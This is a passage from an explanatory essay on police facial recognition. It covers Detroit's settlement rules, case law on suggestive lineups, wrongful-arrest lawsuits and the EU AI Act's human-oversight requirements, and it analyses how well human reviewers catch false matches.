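- Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, which rules out a theft of watches from a shop.
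- Any warrant request must include a report on the search. It shows the original image and any edited version, lists features that make the result less reliable, and gives the number and dates of the suspect's other photographs in the database.

The last item would have helped a judge notice that Williams's newer licence photograph hadn't come up as a likely match. The required disclosures still leave out the similarity score and the other candidates' faces, so a judge can't see how many of them looked just as much like the thief.

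Some terms may achieve less than they seem to. One bans any lineup photograph "derived from facial recognition". If that covers only the photograph the search returned, police can comply by using another photograph of the same person. They had already done this with Williams and Porcha Woodruff, and the witnesses still picked them. The list of acceptable further evidence includes "eyewitness testimony". A neighbour who saw the suspect running from the scene would add substantial evidence, but a written statement from the person who picked the suspect from the lineup would add almost none, so supervisors have to tell the two apart.

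A binding rule can also stay in force after the science behind it is disputed. The settlement requires police to show photographs one at a time, and for four years the city may not propose weakening that requirement. Psychologists no longer agree that this method is better.

The penalties and checks are serious. The policy makes dismissal the penalty for misconduct, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Police must also tell a civilian board every week how many searches they ran, how many leads the searches produced and whether they confirmed any violations.

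None of this measures whether the rules prevent wrongful arrests. The settlement orders an audit of earlier cases, but the audit stops at August 2023, before the new rules, so it can only uncover old mistakes. Only three wrongful arrests in Detroit had become public by 2023, so a few years without another would prove little. It would be more useful to know how many leads detectives ruled out before any lineup or arrest, and on what evidence. In 2023, Detroit's police chief said, according to CBS News, that there must be other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. If that test works, it should rule out many people the software picked out.

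### Certainty as a sign of reliability

A defendant can ask a judge to exclude an identification from the trial. The main American test comes from *Manson v. Brathwaite*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. An undercover officer had bought heroin and, two days later, identified the seller from a single photograph. The state conceded that using a single photograph was suggestive, but the Court found the identification reliable and so allowed it.

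Under *Manson*, a judge first decides whether the police used an unduly suggestive procedure, according to the chapter *Motions To Suppress Identification Testimony* in a manual for defence lawyers. If they did, the judge weighs the procedure's corrupting effect against five signs of reliability: how well the witness could see the culprit, how much attention she paid, how accurately she described him beforehand, how certain she was when she identified him, and how much time had passed since the crime.

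A detective who says "Good" after an identification can lead the witness to report a better view, closer attention and greater certainty. These are three of the five signs judges use to assess reliability, so a suggestive remark can make the identification look more reliable to the judge who is supposed to correct for it.

The Court weighed reliability because excluding every suggestive identification would also keep correct ones from the jury, and some guilty people would go free. Counting a witness's certainty also makes sense if she states it before anyone reacts to her choice, as Wixted and Wells argue. *Manson* refers to certainty at the identification, not at the trial, but doesn't require police to record it before they say anything to the witness.

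Several state courts have rejected the test under their states' constitutions. New Mexico's supreme court ruled in 2020 that judges must exclude an identification if the police procedure was unnecessarily suggestive and likely to produce a mistake, even if the witness is certain. In 2011, New Jersey's supreme court adopted a framework that gives less weight to signs of reliability that suggestion can distort. California's supreme court in 2021 suspended the part of a standard jury instruction that told jurors to consider a witness's certainty.

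A lookalike found by software poses a different problem, because courts first ask whether the lineup was suggestive. If the fillers fit the description and nobody hints at whom to pick, a judge may find nothing suggestive and never consider whether the identification is reliable. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that unreliability isn't enough to exclude an identification without some improper police conduct. Daigle Law Group's *No Police, No Suppression* (2026) describes a recent case where a federal appeals court allowed an identification even though the witness had seen a picture from a friend before the lineup.

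For cases like Woodruff's, the ACLU argues that police create the suggestion themselves when they surround a close match with fillers who look less like the culprit. That argument would be harder to make if a bank's investigator had run the search and given police only a name.

Even when a judge does exclude an identification, the defendant may already have spent a long time in jail, as Christopher Gatlin had.

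### Woodruff and Osorio in court

A person who is wrongly arrested can sue the police for damages, but usually faces two obstacles. First, if a magistrate approved the arrest warrant, the person generally has to prove that the officer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement or left something out, and that this affected whether there was probable cause. Second, qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.

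Woodruff lost on the first. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called her arrest and detention troubling but ruled for the officer, LaShauntia Oliver (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Woodruff had argued that a short visit to her home would have shown that she was eight months pregnant. Levy found no law that required Oliver, who knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff, to keep investigating.

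Oliver did have Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. She left this out of the warrant request. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent but was neither reckless nor important enough, since the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view.

Police could also have looked for the real suspect without relying on anyone's judgment of a face match. The victim said the suspect called herself Trinidad. A man whom police caught driving the stolen car recognised her in an image, gave the same name and said they were Facebook friends. Under a rule like Detroit's current one, a supervisor would have had a good reason to ask about this lead before approving a lineup that included Woodruff.

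Levy did not decide whether the search had tainted the lineup. The ACLU argued in its brief that it had, and Levy found the brief's points about the technology compelling, but Woodruff's lawyer told the court that he wasn't adopting the argument. In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case similar enough to warn her.

That reasoning can become circular. If judges grant immunity because there is no earlier case, without deciding whether the officer broke the law, there will be no earlier case for the next officer either. For this reason, the ACLU had asked Levy to decide that question first. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025). The following April, a brief by NACDL (2026), a defence lawyers' association, still cited only Levy's ruling.

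Osorio has done better so far. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his suit against Ryan Kilmer, the Florence detective. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and he declined to grant Kilmer immunity at this stage. Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

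Meredith ruled early in the case, when a judge normally assumes the plaintiff's account is true, while Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win. The two rulings are also compatible, because the victim in Woodruff's case had picked her from a lineup, and Meredith's phrase applies only to an unsupported AI conclusion. Neither judge has decided whether a lineup built on a search can supply probable cause. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so a federal appeal in a similar case could settle the question for both states.

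Cleveland police got a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert without telling the judge that they were relying on facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The trial judge suppressed the evidence because of the omission. Prosecutors appealed, and lawyers were still filing briefs in April 2026. If Tolbert is guilty, the ruling could help him avoid conviction. But such a ruling also gives police a much stronger reason to disclose a facial recognition search than an unenforced policy does.

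In all three cases, it mattered what the officer told the judge who approved the warrant. Detroit's disclosure rule should make misleading requests rarer, but it also shifts the job of checking the request to the judge, who sees the software's match and a detective's conclusion before deciding. If the judge approves a weak request that discloses everything, the wrongly arrested person may find it harder to win damages from the officer.

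### The European rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any "high-risk" system, a category that includes many uses in hiring, education, border control and criminal justice. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them.

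Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness seems to be a weak defence. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI misled raters even though they had been warned repeatedly.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a video to a database, Article 14 adds a stronger rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake could put someone in jail. Article 26 also forbids police to rely solely on a match from recorded footage for a decision that harms someone's legal position. This is a European version of the lead-only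 rule, and it also leaves open what counts as additional evidence.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if the same false matches tend to fool both reviewers. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted 21% of the false matches that programs made at a strict setting. If two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would accept about 4% of these matches. But suppose that three in ten false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 56% of the time, and that each accepts 6% of the others. Each reviewer would still accept 21% overall, but both would accept about 10%. A second reviewer would still be worth having, since the number of errors would fall by about half.

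The benefit could be smaller still if the second person knows what the first decided. In Woodruff's case, an investigator chose her from the candidate list, a second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. Levy noted there was no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed the list. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that the second person must do more than sign the first one's form, but the article doesn't explicitly require either person to compare the faces before learning what the software concluded.

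It is too early to judge Article 14 by its results. Its duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for biometric identification.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make matters worse. The 41 policies he examined relied on people to do things that research finds they do badly, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. A government can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. The vendor and the agency can escape blame without anyone asking whether the agency should have used the system at all.

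Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Human review sometimes works, as it did in the Los Angeles study by Worledge and colleagues. That study doesn't refute Green, because he wants an agency to produce this kind of evidence first. The Detroit police had no comparable evidence that a lineup would catch a wrong match.

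Another reply is that human reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be needed to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people it affects with dignity. Osorio can sue a detective partly because a detective asked for the warrant. But making reviewers responsible for decisions they have no power to change can be unfair to them and useless to everyone else. Oliver testified that she realised Woodruff was the wrong person as soon as she saw her in custody. She said she told a superior, tried to reach prosecutors and spoke to the magistrate. Woodruff was released on bond that evening, but the charges stood for nearly three more weeks.

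A law can also require review that nobody has time to do properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for real review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the shortfall by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito cites research showing that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less likely to be valid.

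Naito proposes capping how much material enters review. Naito's projections rest on assumed growth rates, and the argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work, as in patent offices and courts. Hospitals can more easily match staffing to patient numbers. Still, if an oversight law sets no minimum time per case, an agency can comply even when its reviewers barely look at each one.

### Requiring a reviewer or protecting the reviewer's judgment

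Most of the laws and policies here do much more to put a person in the process than to let that person reach an independent answer.

| Rule | What someone must do | What protects their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lead-only policy | Find something besides the search result | Nothing |
| Detroit, lineups | View photographs and state a confidence | Double-blind procedure, and no mention of the search |
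| Detroit, search results | Have a second examiner and a supervisor approve the lead | Nothing hides the first examiner's choice |
| Article 14, general duty | Oversee the system and override it if necessary | Awareness of automation bias |
| Article 14, biometric matches | Have two people confirm the match | They must do so separately, but may know the system's answer |

Detroit's rules protect witnesses well from suggestion, but not the city's own examiners. A small change that would help is to give the second examiner the original image and the whole candidate list without revealing whom the first examiner chose. The second examiner would then record a choice or "none of these". If the two disagreed, police would have a warning before they involved a witness.

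Courts would need that record to enforce such a rule. They can check that two people signed a form, but the signatures don't show whether the second person compared the faces or just trusted the first.
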